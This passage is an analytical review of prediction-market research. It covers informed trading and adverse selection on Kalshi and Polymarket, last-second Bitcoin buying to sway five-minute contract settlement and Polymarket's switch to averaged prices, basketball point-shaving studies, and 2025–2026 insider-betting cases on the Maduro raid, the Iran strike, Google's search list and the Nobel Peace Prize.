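In Glosten and Milgrom's theory, market makers who often lose to insiders widen their spreads and may eventually stop trading. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) tests this on 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026. It compares "single-name" contracts, which concern one company or person (such as whether a chief executive will leave), with "broad-based" contracts, which concern things like inflation or the S&P 500. No small group is likely to have decisive information about the outcome of a broad-based contract.

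In the first test, a given amount of buying or selling moved the price significantly more in single-name contracts, and the change was almost entirely permanent. When a large order moves the price only by using up the available offers, the price should drift back afterward. A lasting change therefore suggests that the traders knew something.

As the theory predicts, spreads were wider on single-name contracts, but only modestly. Bartlett and O'Hara had usable bid and ask prices for only about 7% of the trades, mostly in larger markets, so this result is less certain than the one on price changes. Surprisingly, makers earned more where they faced better-informed customers, making 1.91 cents per single-name contract and 0.82 cents per broad-based one.

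Makers could afford the losses because other customers overpaid. Takers in single-name contracts bought Yes in about 60% of trades, but only 31% of these contracts settled as Yes. Makers therefore held the winning side of 63.4% of the contracts they traded. They made a profit because they won often enough to offset an average loss of 23.13 cents with an average gain of 16.34 cents.

Makers rarely earn that profit by reselling quickly, as they would in the stock market. Bartlett and O'Hara found that the typical maker on Polymarket keeps the whole position until settlement. If the counterparty was an insider, the maker then loses the full distance between the price and the outcome. Bartlett and O'Hara write the condition for staying in business as:

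s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

Here s is what the maker earns from the spread per contract, α is the share of trading that is informed, σ is the average amount by which other customers overpay per contract, and ℓ is the maker's loss on a contract traded with an informed customer. Suppose one contract in ten is traded with an informed customer and loses the maker 50 cents, and the spread brings in 1 cent per contract. The maker breaks even if other customers overpay by about 4.4 cents on average. If other customers paid a fair price, the spread would have to bring in 5 cents per contract for the maker to break even.

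A contract on whether Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026 opened at 62 cents on February 3 and briefly reached 95. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and the Wall Street Journal reported that fraternity brothers traded on what they had heard. The next day people bought large amounts of No, and the price of Yes fell to about 40 cents. Bezos did not attend. Makers, the traders who post offers for others to accept, lost money to the early buyers of No. But they also sold 518,000 Yes contracts to other traders at an average of 19 cents, and finished $29,274 ahead.

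The contract on the actor Mark Wahlberg opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until the day of the game, which he also missed. Makers earned $1.18 million. A few days before the game, the prices gave the public a better forecast for Bezos, where a family secret had leaked, than for Wahlberg, where apparently nobody had traded on one. Two contracts can't establish a general rule, but these fit what Manne and Hanson would predict.

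These results answer Bainbridge's question about who would bet against someone who can't lose. On Kalshi, market makers do, and optimistic bettors cover the makers' losses to insiders by overpaying. The market in single-name contracts is busy partly because of this overpayment, but it also makes the forecasts too high. Across the whole range of prices, these contracts settled as Yes less often than their prices implied. If skilled traders corrected that bias completely, the forecast would be better calibrated, but makers would lose the income that covers their losses and would have to widen their spreads or leave.

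Bartlett and O'Hara also looked for a way to detect informed trading as it happens. In single-name contracts priced between 30 and 70 cents, when nearly all recent takers had bought the same side, that side tended to win and makers tended to lose money afterward. In broad-based contracts, one-sided buying predicted neither. The signal would be useful to a market maker, but it doesn't show whether the takers were trading on inside information or research.

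### How much of the price moved before the news

The studies of wallets ask who traded suspiciously. Another approach asks how much of the answer was already in the price before the public heard it. *ForesightFlow* (2026) introduced an Information Leakage Score for this purpose:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 cents just before the news and pays $1, its score is 0.5 because half of the total price change came early. Either a leak or good analysis could cause this, so we can't tell from the score who moved the price.

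In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) could apply the formula to only 88 of 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military action, company announcements and regulatory decisions. For most of the others, his program could not identify from the wording what kind of event would settle the contract, and many events had no single moment at which they became public.

Only 12 of the 88 scores held up when he changed the time of the news slightly. He used a language model to find each event's date, and a second, independent search found exactly the same date in only 57.8% of cases, below his target of 90%. In an earlier test on a single contract about US forces entering Iran, the score was 0.11 with one choice of time and −0.33 with another.

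The method also failed on the cases it was designed for. Of 32 contracts from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, Nechepurenko could score only one, on the approval of a Bitcoin investment fund. Its score was 0.012, so almost none of the price change came before the news. He could not classify 14 of the others because they used ambiguous terms such as "strike" or "custody". People may be more likely to bet on secrets in vaguely worded contracts, but he had no comparison group to test this.

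He split the contracts he could score into six groups by subject and period. The median score was negative in every group, ranging from −0.16 to −0.88, meaning that prices had typically moved away from the outcome before the news.

Part of the reason is that these contracts have deadlines. Suppose a contract pays if a minister resigns within 90 days, it opens at 40 cents, and she is equally likely to resign on any day that she is still in office. After 60 quiet days, 30 days remain and the fair price is about 16 cents. If she then resigns without warning, the score is (16 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or −0.4, even though the price was right throughout. If an insider had pushed the price from 16 cents to 30 before she resigned, the score would still be negative.

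Nechepurenko corrected for this by comparing the price just before the news with the price expected after that much time had passed. For recent contracts on formal regulatory decisions, the median rose from −0.21 to −0.02, which suggests that the passage of time explained nearly all of the original negative value. For recent military and company contracts, it rose from −0.55 to −0.34. For scheduled announcements, it barely changed, at −0.84, and its margin of error lay entirely below zero. He found no general pattern of leaks, but this is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because there were few usable contracts and their dates were uncertain.

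### Do insiders' orders improve the forecast?

In the April version of their paper, Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that when the 1,950 flagged accounts bought more than they sold, the price tended to rise in the next period and the event tended to happen. Both results are partly circular, because an account had to make at least $1,000 to be flagged, and a winning contract's price must eventually rise to a dollar.

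crypto.news reports that the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as the skilled traders did. They may have had better information, or they may have traded in quieter markets, where any order moves the price further. The researchers concluded that this trading was too concentrated in separate events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

They also looked for an effect on pricing error, the distance between the price and the eventual outcome. According to Nechepurenko, more trading by the flagged accounts did not significantly reduce it. This is the most direct evidence available on whether insiders improve prices, and it doesn't support the claim that they do. But an insider earns most where the price is most wrong, so she will tend to choose contracts with large errors. A simple comparison of contracts could therefore make her trades look useless even if every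 one of them brought the price closer to the eventual outcome.

An insider may also improve a price indirectly, because other traders can see her wallet's bets and copy them. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes large traders and automated programs copying the positions of likely insiders before military strikes. In Kyle's model, an insider reveals her information slowly, but on a public ledger her imitators may move it into the price within hours. Copying would also help a manipulator who opened a new wallet and bet like an insider, since her imitators would push the false price further.

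The data suggest that a complete ban on insiders would reduce Polymarket's average accuracy only slightly, because skilled traders do most of the forecasting. The loss could be much larger on a question whose answer only a few people know. For instance, the price of the eventual winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize rose from under 2% to over 70% in the hours before the announcement, and public research is unlikely to have produced that rise.

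Removing insiders' trades from the data would not show the effect of a ban, because their imitators would not have traded either. Some outside analysts might also have done more research if they had not expected to trade against insiders, as Fishman and Hagerty's theory suggests. Comparing Kalshi with Polymarket would not isolate the effect of a ban, since the exchanges have different customers and contracts.

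An exchange could get closer with an experiment on several hundred similar contracts on company earnings. It could verify traders' employers, exclude each company's employees from trading on a random half of the contracts, and compare the two halves' Brier scores the day before each announcement. Some insiders would get around the check by using a friend's account, so the experiment would measure the effect of a ban as it could be enforced in practice, which is what a regulator needs to know. But as in any test based on Brier scores, prices would count as good forecasts even when deciders had caused the outcomes they traded on.

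## Trading data: measured distortion of events and settlement prices

To find out whether traders change the things they bet on, a researcher has to know what would have happened without the bets. That is rarely possible for a resignation or a product launch, but it is easier for the price of Bitcoin, because exchanges had recorded every trade for years before anyone could bet on how the price would move in the next five minutes.

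Polymarket opened that bet to the public on February 12, 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading before and after the launch, in the most detailed measurement so far of settlement manipulation in a prediction market.

### Winning a five-minute bet by buying Bitcoin

A new contract opens every five minutes, day and night, with two sides, "Up" and "Down". Until August 2026, single readings from the Chainlink service settled each contract.

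Suppose Bitcoin opens at $100,000 and stands at $99,980 with ten seconds left. A trader holds 10,000 Up contracts that cost her an average of 40 cents. If the price doesn't change, she will lose $4,000.

She now buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Her orders use up the cheapest offers and raise the price to $100,050. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between exchanges, quickly raise the price elsewhere. Chainlink's reading ends above $100,000, and her contracts pay $10,000. After the close she sells the Bitcoin. If she gets 0.05% less than she paid, she loses $850 on it and finishes $5,150 ahead. In the profit formula for deciders, the $850 is her cost of causing the event.

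Her position and her purchase are close to the averages that Dai and colleagues found in suspicious windows, but the 0.05% loss is only an illustration. Her method is called cash-settlement manipulation, which the economists Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analyzed in 1992 for futures that pay out in cash according to a market price. A five-minute contract suits this method well because Bitcoin usually moves so little in that time. In half of the windows, its price ended within 0.066% of where it began.

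### More liquid, but less informative

The trader in the example knows nothing about what Bitcoin is worth, so manipulators like this one lower the share of late buyers who are informed. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who buy in the last seconds normally have some real information. If 20 manipulators join them, the informed share falls to 25%. A market maker on Binance then loses less often to informed buyers, so he can sell at a lower price and offer larger amounts. This makes the market more liquid, so people can trade more without moving the price.

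The price becomes less informative for the same reason. When an informed trader buys in the last seconds, the market maker raises his price by less than he would have before. In Dai and colleagues' model, the manipulator also takes a turn that an informed trader might have used, so less information reaches the market.

The more often the trader pushes the price, the more the market maker discounts late purchases, so each push moves the price less. In Dai and colleagues' main example, she does best by making only about 4% of contract purchases.

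Ordinary holders of the Up contract lose even if they never trade with the manipulator. Suppose Bitcoin falls early in the window and someone with no interest in the contract buys Bitcoin at the end. Without manipulation, that purchase brings the price back to its starting point, and Up has an even chance of paying out. If the market maker suspects manipulation, he raises the price by less, and it probably ends slightly too low for Up to pay out. In the example, ordinary buyers pay 50 cents for a contract that pays out 47% of the time. The contract's spread is zero, so they can't see this disadvantage in the quoted prices.

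The model assumes that Bitcoin market makers watch the contract market and know how often manipulators trade there. Dai and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the same game repeats hundreds of times a day on a public ledger.

### What changed after the launch

Dai and colleagues compared the period from February 12 to April 8, 2026, with a baseline from July 1 to October 8, 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts. They divided every five minutes into 30 ten-second intervals and compared the last interval with the first 25, so that a general rise in Bitcoin trading would not count as a push.

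Net order flow on Binance (the gap between the dollar value of buying and selling) in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% higher after the launch than in the baseline. Price movements in those seconds were 15% larger. The amount of Bitcoin on offer near the current price was 5% higher, as the model predicts.

The effect was strongest when a push could easily decide the bet. In about 6% of windows, Up still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others. Traders on Binance also offered about 19% more Bitcoin in them, while Polymarket's market makers, who stood to lose if a push succeeded, cut the amount they offered by about 64%.

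In the close finishes, about a quarter of the price movement in the last ten seconds also reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with about a tenth in other windows. There was no such reversal before the launch. Lasting price changes suggest informed trading, while these quick reversals are good evidence that some of the late trading carried no information.

In the median five-minute window, about 105,000 one-dollar contracts changed hands, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The smaller market could still move the larger one because a manipulator only has to shift the Bitcoin price a little in the last few seconds.

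### When near-certain bets lost

To find the windows with the largest pushes, Dai and colleagues then divided net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same window. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, "manipulated". In each of these, the final flow was at least 16 times the typical flow. The measure uses neither the contract's price nor its result. The labeled windows fell more often at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move Bitcoin.

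The table shows how often the less likely side won when the push favored it:

| Price of the favored side, ten seconds before the close | Less likely side won, normal windows | Less likely side won, with a push in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

When someone pushed against a side that traders considered at least 90% certain to win, that side lost about one time in three. Traders who paid less than 10 cents for the other side would have more than tripled their money on average.

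These figures show that large late orders decide bets, but not why people placed the orders. A fund buying Bitcoin for reasons unrelated to the contract would move the price just as far. When the favored side stood at 90 cents or more, 304 of the large pushes went against it and 300 went with it, although there is little to gain by helping a side that has almost won. Dai and colleagues see the 304 as frequent attempts to overturn the result. But the split would also be about even if many of the orders had nothing to do with the contract, so the "manipulated" group probably includes some windows without manipulation. The reversals and the timing of the launch are better evidence of intent.

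### The 821 wallets

Polymarket's ledger shows which wallets made money on the contracts. Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract, 821 met both criteria.

| Group | Wallets | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in normal windows |
|---|---|---|---|
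| Suspected manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Retail traders lost an average of $4,715 per manipulated window, compared with $221 per normal one. The figures leave out exchange fees and whatever the manipulators lost on Bitcoin itself. Binance's trading records don't include traders' identities, so Dai and colleagues could not match any wallet to the orders that moved the price.

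They acknowledge that they chose the 821 wallets for their profits and did not observe anyone's intentions. Selecting on profit also picks out lucky gamblers, as it does in the screens for insiders. Lucky gamblers should break even everywhere else, and these wallets did. Taking the winners out of the retail group also makes its losses look larger. Other cutoffs put the suspected manipulators' profits between $4.1 million and $10.0 million, but all of them select on profit. A cleaner test would measure the wallets' profits in windows not used to select them, as Gómez-Cram and colleagues did for skill.

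### The hedging explanation

The late Bitcoin orders could have an innocent purpose. A market maker who has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises. He can protect himself by buying Bitcoin, and his purchases might unintentionally push the price above the contracts' threshold.

Dai and colleagues argue that hedging by market makers doesn't explain the pushes. When one side of the contract is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet pushes overturned a third of such bets. The timing doesn't fit hedging either. Market makers build up their positions steadily over the five minutes, but in windows with an upward push, net Bitcoin buying was still around zero after 215 seconds, and about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds.

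Their third reason is the hardest to dispute. In those windows, market makers together were short about 1,350 Up contracts on average, so they could lose at most around $1,400, which is far too little to require $1.7 million of Bitcoin as a hedge.

### Would a longer window help?

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute version of the contract, settled the same way, since October 2025. Dai and colleagues studied it in the four months before the five-minute version appeared. Because many trading programs act on the quarter hour, the researchers compared these closes with quarter hours before the contract existed. Order flow in the last ten seconds was only 7% higher, and they found no measurable effect on the size of price movements and no reversal.

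They attribute this to the length of the window. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet. In their model, the chance that a push decides the bet falls toward zero as the window grows.

The data only partly support this explanation. About 4% of the fifteen-minute windows were still close to even ten seconds before the end, compared with 6% of the five-minute ones. That difference seems too small to explain the gap between 7% and 50%. Order flow rose by only about 27% even in the close finishes, where a push could have worked, but there were only about 230 such finishes.

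An appendix to the study suggests that traders later began pushing the price for the fifteen-minute contract too. At 132 closes after February 2026, the fifteen-minute contract was near even but the five-minute one was not. The final jump in order flow at those closes was about three times as large as when neither contract was near even. Traders may have learned the technique by then. A longer window gives them fewer opportunities to use it, but doesn't seem to stop them from taking those.

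### What happened when Polymarket averaged the price

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. According to Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026), the exchange stopped using single price readings on August 7. It began settling the five-minute contract on a 30-second average, then lengthened the window to 60 seconds on August 14. The opening price became an average too. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

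Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the first change with 79 days under the 60-second average. Order flow in the last ten seconds fell from 30% above the 2025 baseline before the change to 13% above it afterward. This late order flow no longer moved the price by an unusual amount or was concentrated in close finishes. Before the change, pushes against a side priced at 90 cents or more succeeded 27% of the time. Under the average, the less likely side won 2.5% of the time after such a push, compared with 2.0% in normal windows. For the period under the average, the contract's price was measured 60 seconds before the close.

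In the 79 days before the change to a 60-second average, 921 wallets met the rule for suspected manipulators and made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, the same wallets made $8,000 in such windows. Publicity may have scared some of them away, but 323 were still trading, in about 1,850 windows each.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people chosen for past winnings usually do worse later. To look for manipulators who had adapted by spreading their orders over the whole minute, Dai and colleagues applied the profit rule to the windows with the largest one-minute flows. They found 184 qualifying wallets, with profits of $1.1 million in those windows. These wallets won no more often there than in normal windows, so they were probably lucky or generally good traders. Their $1.1 million is therefore a rough estimate of what selection alone can produce,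 and it is too small to explain the earlier $7.4 million, even allowing for a fall of more than a third in betting volume. Most of the earlier profit probably came from pushing the price.

Upsets were still more common than usual when flows over the full minute were large. Those flows could have been attempts to move the price or reactions to news. Dai and colleagues found that no more money changed hands in those windows than in others. This is unusually good evidence that averaging, one of several possible designs, works, at least for a heavily traded asset.

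### Basketball teams that won by too little

Traders in the Bitcoin contract change the reading that settles the bet, whereas players in sport can change the event itself. Researchers have been looking for signs that players do this for much longer.

American bookmakers often take bets on the margin of victory. If a team is favored by 14 points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by more than 14. A player who takes a bribe to keep the margin down is "point shaving". He can miss a shot or two and still win the game, which makes the offer more tempting than a bribe to lose.

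In *Point Shaving*, Wolfers (2006) looked for signs that players had shaved points in 44,120 college basketball games played between 1989 and 2005. He reasoned that in honest games, a team favored by 14 should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006) gives his main results. Favorites as a whole beat the bookmakers' margin 50.01% of the time, but teams favored by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time, and they fell just short of it unusually often. He estimated that players had shaved points in about 6% of the games with strong favorites, or about 500 games. That implies roughly 8,000 such games, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large in a sample of that size.

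In KSUT's interview *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers put the share at around 5% of games. He thought this looked similar to surveys in which one or two percent of players admitted involvement, although the surveys counted players rather than games.

His conclusion depends on bookmakers setting the margin where results are equally likely to fall above or below it. Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach tested that assumption in *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving*, using bets on the total points scored. Gamblers much prefer to bet on high scores, so bookmakers set the line a little too high, and results fall just under it more often than just over. Gamblers also like to bet on favorites. If bookmakers set the margin too high for the same reason, strong favorites will fall just short of it more often even when no one is bribed.

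*No Foul* (University of Illinois, 2006) reports another reason to doubt the size of Wolfers's estimate. The strongest favorites are mostly the best teams, so the estimate would mean either that the very best teams shaved points or that a large share of all players sometimes did.

A later study, *Failing to Cover*, revived the suspicion. It found that results had two peaks, one on each side of where honest games should fall. It attributes these peaks to some favorites winning by too little and some underdogs losing by too much. The two kinds of cheating partly cancel out in the average, so a researcher who checks only how often favorites beat the margin could miss both.

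The basketball researchers had a large sample but no clear comparison. They could not observe the same teams before anyone could bet on them, and no bookmaker suddenly made cheating pointless by changing its rules. Dai and colleagues had both a launch date and a rule change to compare across, so their evidence is stronger even though it covers only a few months.

### Why a single pitch is easier to rig than a game

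In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, a major league baseball team, with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. According to the indictment, the gamblers knew in advance that certain pitches would be slow or miss the strike zone, and won at least $450,000 by betting on them. Both pitchers pleaded not guilty.

A pitcher can do little to guarantee that his team loses, because his teammates, the opponents and luck all affect the result. If playing badly raises the chance of defeat from 50% to 65%, he gains an average of 15 cents on each one-dollar contract, and he may damage his career. Now suppose traders can also bet on whether his next pitch will miss the strike zone, which normally happens 36% of the time. He can make a miss almost certain and gain up to 64 cents per contract, unless the batter swings at the bad pitch. One bad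 pitch hardly affects the game, so throwing it does him little harm.

It also barely shows in his statistics. If he deliberately misses with 10 pitches out of 1,000, his share of misses rises from 36% to about 36.6%, and chance alone commonly moves that figure by 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Investigators would have to notice the bets instead.

Few people want to take the other side of large bets on single acts, which helps protect these bets from manipulation. A stranger who stakes thousands of dollars on one pitch attracts attention, but he could bet far more on a championship game unnoticed. Single acts are easy to rig, but each one earns a limited amount, so cheats have to repeat the trick and risk leaving a pattern.

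Averaging helped in the Bitcoin contract for the same reason. A minute's average depends on many more trades than a single reading does, just as the result of a game depends on hundreds of pitches. Macey and Enriques therefore consider contracts on "granular outcomes" that a trader can influence the most prone to corruption.

### What nobody has measured

The wallet and order studies of Polymarket and Kalshi don't show how often traders have changed a political or corporate event. The methods that worked for Bitcoin are hard to apply to such events. When a trader pushes a price, it falls back within seconds, which is a sign of manipulation, but a minister's resignation to win a bet doesn't reverse in the same way. Exchanges also tend to list events already in the news, so the period before a contract opened is a poor guide to what would have happened without the contract.

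Counting outcomes would miss many of the events that traders cause. If 1,000 unrelated contracts each trade at 5 cents and the prices are right, about 50 events should happen, and chance will often make the number seven higher or lower. Ten extra events caused by traders would be hard to distinguish from luck. Bürgi and colleagues also found that unlikely events on Kalshi tend to be overpriced, which means they happen less often than their prices imply. This shortfall could completely hide the extra events.

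Small corporate acts may be the best place to start measuring whether betting changes events. Exchanges offer contracts on whether an executive will say a particular word when presenting a company's results, and transcripts of these presentations go back many years. An exchange could list suitable words, offer contracts on a random half of them, and let researchers compare how often executives said the words in each half. If betting made executives more likely to say a word, they would say the words with contracts more often than the others.

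The comparison would miss manipulation by executives who bet Yes on some contracts and No on others. An executive who says the word when he has bought Yes and avoids it when he has bought No could decide every contract without changing the average frequency. Researchers would need to know which bets were his to detect this.

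## Cases: traders who knew the outcome and traders who could decide it

Studies of wallets and orders seldom identify suspicious traders by name, but in 2026 prosecutors, regulators and the exchanges named several. The same four questions apply to each case: what the trader knew, whether he could change the outcome, how far and how early the public price moved, and who lost. Some of the accusations are still unproven.

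### The soldier and the capture of Maduro

Before dawn on January 3, 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army soldier, had helped plan the operation since about December 8. They say he opened a Polymarket account around December 26 and made about 13 bets, all on Yes, on whether by January 31 Maduro would lose power, US forces would be in Venezuela, the US would invade, or President Trump would invoke war powers. He allegedly staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881.

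Early press reports gave a larger sum. Axios' *$30,000 Maduro bet sparks debate over insider trading in prediction markets* put the winnings of a then unidentified account at $436,760. If that figure was everything the account collected, including its stake, it nearly matches the total of the stake and the alleged profit, which is $442,915.

On the prosecutors' figures, Van Dyke paid about 7.5 cents for every dollar he collected, so his orders cannot have pushed the price up very far. Someone who checked Polymarket while he was buying would have thought Maduro's removal that month unlikely. Kyle's theory predicts this, because a lone insider does best while his orders look like everybody else's. Polymarket had been listing contracts on Maduro's fall since 2025, so one more buyer of Yes could easily have looked like another trader guessing that he would fall.

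Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the suspected insider trading "a feature, not a bug" and a social good, Axios reports. The supposed social good is a better public forecast, but with the contract at 7.5 cents, the forecast had hardly improved. If the allegations are true, the trader made $410,000 while giving people who followed the market price almost no useful information.

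The people who sold him Yes lost roughly what he won. His lawyers say that nobody can identify them. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) describes an October hearing at which one of the lawyers asked to whom his client would pay restitution. It is a fair practical question, because a trader who sold Yes to the client may have bought it from someone else minutes earlier. The total loss is still known, because every dollar won in such a market comes from another trader.

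The trades alone did not prove that the winner was an insider. A gambling industry consultant quoted by Axios pointed out in January that news of the planned raid had reached several media outlets, so the bettor might have been someone outside the government. Investigators also had other information. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* quotes a post on X in which Polymarket said it had referred the user to the Justice Department. Prosecutors also allege that three days after the raid, Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email.

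Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to open in Manhattan on December 7, according to Cohen (2026), in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*. The judge had appeared skeptical of his attempt to get the charges dismissed, but Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the trial still has to settle whether the contracts are "swaps", a legal category that some charges depend on. A week earlier, his lawyer argued that prosecutors could not show any link between the alleged crimes and New York, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

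### Six wallets and the strike on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Polymarket traders had been able to bet on whether the US would strike by that day. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes blockchain records, identified six wallets that made about $1.2 million on this bet, though some press reports put the figure closer to $1 million. The owners had funded most of these wallets within the previous day and bought some of their contracts for around 10 cents, hours before the first explosions.

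This looks much like the Maduro bets, but the evidence of inside knowledge is weaker. Newspapers had been covering the American military build-up for weeks, so an attack at some point was a reasonable guess, though the date was secret. Exchanges list such contracts with a series of deadlines, and people buy the next one each time a deadline passes, so some of them eventually hold the right one without knowing the date.

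The owners of the six wallets could have been officers, friends of officers or gamblers, and we can't determine which from the timing of their purchases. Even if they knew an attack was coming, the public learned little from their trades, because a reader who saw a price of 10 cents on the last day would have concluded that an attack was unlikely.

### The engineer and the most-searched list

Google publishes a list of the year's top searches each December, and Polymarket lets people bet on who will be on it. In late 2025 an account called AlphaRaccoon won 22 of 23 such bets. In May 2026 prosecutors said the account belonged to Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google, who had allegedly looked up the answers in company data. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) puts his alleged profit at $1.2 million,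 while Axios had reported nearly $1 million before anyone was charged.

According to the complaint, Polymarket's price implied a near-zero chance that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person when Spagnuolo bet on him. A small stake at that price could bring a large profit. ABC News's description of the complaint includes nothing to suggest that he could change the ranking. A colleague who chose the categories or the cut-off date might have been able to change it.

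Google said that he had found the material with a tool available to all employees. If so, tens of thousands of people could have known the answer, and competition among them should have moved the price quickly, as it did in Plott and Sunder's laboratory. But the price was still near zero. Presumably most employees never looked, or looked and obeyed the rules, so an employee who looked and broke the rules could still profit.

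Few people, if any, would have benefited from a better forecast, because the list was coming out on December 4 anyway and hardly anyone makes plans that depend on which singer tops it. The traders on the other side lost more than $1 million, and Google lost control of its marketing material. On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. The headline of Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) sums up their position.

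### The night before the Nobel Peace Prize

The 2025 Nobel Peace Prize is the clearest case of a secret reaching the public through a price. The five-person committee that chooses the winner made its decision on Monday, October 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025), and was to announce it in Oslo at 11 a.m. on Friday. For three days, the price of a bet on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado stayed low.

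Then, around midnight on Thursday, people began to buy. Mediaite's *Nobel Peace Prize Officials Investigating Suspicious Activity Ahead of Announcement* gives her chances as just under 4% at midnight (slightly above the often-quoted 2%) and nearly 73% by 2 a.m. They were still around 70% just before the announcement, and by then the squared error of the forecast had fallen from about 0.92 to 0.09.

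The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket odds skyrocketed for Maria Corina Machado* reports that Polymarket boasted of having the news more than 12 hours early. But according to the times given in these accounts, the price began to rise about 11 hours before the announcement and peaked about nine hours before, which is still a long lead for a closely guarded secret.

The buyer may not have been an insider. Norwegian officials thought cyber espionage was the most likely explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Norway Suspects Espionage in Nobel Peace Prize Winner Breach* (2025), and were still investigating in mid-October. A hacker doesn't learn the secret through a job or office, but his trades inform the public as well as a committee member's would. By Thursday night, nobody who had only stolen the name could change the result. The five committee members could have changed it until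 Monday, and any of them who had bet before the vote would have been a decider.

Readers got a good forecast, but only a few hours before the announcement. An editor could have used that time to prepare a profile of Machado. The people who had sold contracts on her at 4 cents paid for the forecast, and the committee lost the secrecy it had promised. Machado was living in hiding in Venezuela, so an early leak could also have made her less safe.

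One possible reason the price moved so far in Oslo and so little before the raid on Caracas is that every trader knows, on the night before a Nobel announcement, that somebody has the answer. A burst of buying is then good evidence of a leak, and others copy it. In Glosten and Milgrom's models, too, a purchase moves the price more when traders think insiders are common. Nobody trading the Maduro contract could be sure there was a secret to leak. The Nobel buyers also had only a few hours left to trade, while the soldier allegedly started a week before the raid and could spread out his orders.

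### A warning that the enemy can read

If the soldier's alleged bets had worked as Manne and Hanson would hope, the price would have risen toward a dollar before the helicopters took off, and Maduro's guards could have seen it rising.

How much they would have learned depends on the deadline. They could have inferred from a price of 90 cents on "Maduro out by January 31" that something was coming within four weeks. If the exchange had also listed January 3, they could have compared the two prices and worked out which night to expect it, just as Diercks and colleagues derive the chance of each interest rate from neighboring contracts. A target could therefore learn more from contracts whose deadlines are closer together.

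The general public has less use for such precision. A voter who wants to stop a war needs to know weeks or months ahead that it is likely. A few hours' warning mainly helps people near the target, including guards and civilians who could take shelter. Protecting those civilians is a real argument for an early leak, though it applies more to the bombing of a city than to a raid on one house. But the same signal would have endangered the raiding soldiers, and nobody could have sent it only to the civilians.

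Axios raises the possibility that a government could also flood a market with money to convince an enemy that an attack is about to happen somewhere it is not. At the prices Van Dyke allegedly paid, this would cost very little by military standards. An enemy who knew of the trick would give less weight to every such price, including those nobody had manipulated, as happens with the vaccine maker in Chen and colleagues' model.

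Prediction markets can still be useful to armies. According to a US Army paper described by Axios, specific attacks are hard to predict, but contracts on an armed group's overall activity can be informative. Many people know a little about that activity and can trade on it without revealing an operation. The only people who know much about the date of a single raid have promised to keep it secret, and ordinary readers of the price would lose very little if those people stayed out of the market.

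### A bettor who took part in the event

Van Dyke, a master sergeant, is accused of trading on what he knew, but prosecutors also say that he took part in the raid. That gave him some influence over the event, though far less than a decider like the product head who delays her own phone. Unlike the president, he could not order the operation or call it off.

His alleged bets still gave him a stake in how the raid went. By the prosecutors' figures, he held contracts that would pay about $443,000, so each percentage point he could add to the chance of success by January 31 was worth about $4,400 to him. This probably changed nothing on the night of the raid, because a soldier whose life is at risk already has a reason to want the raid to succeed.

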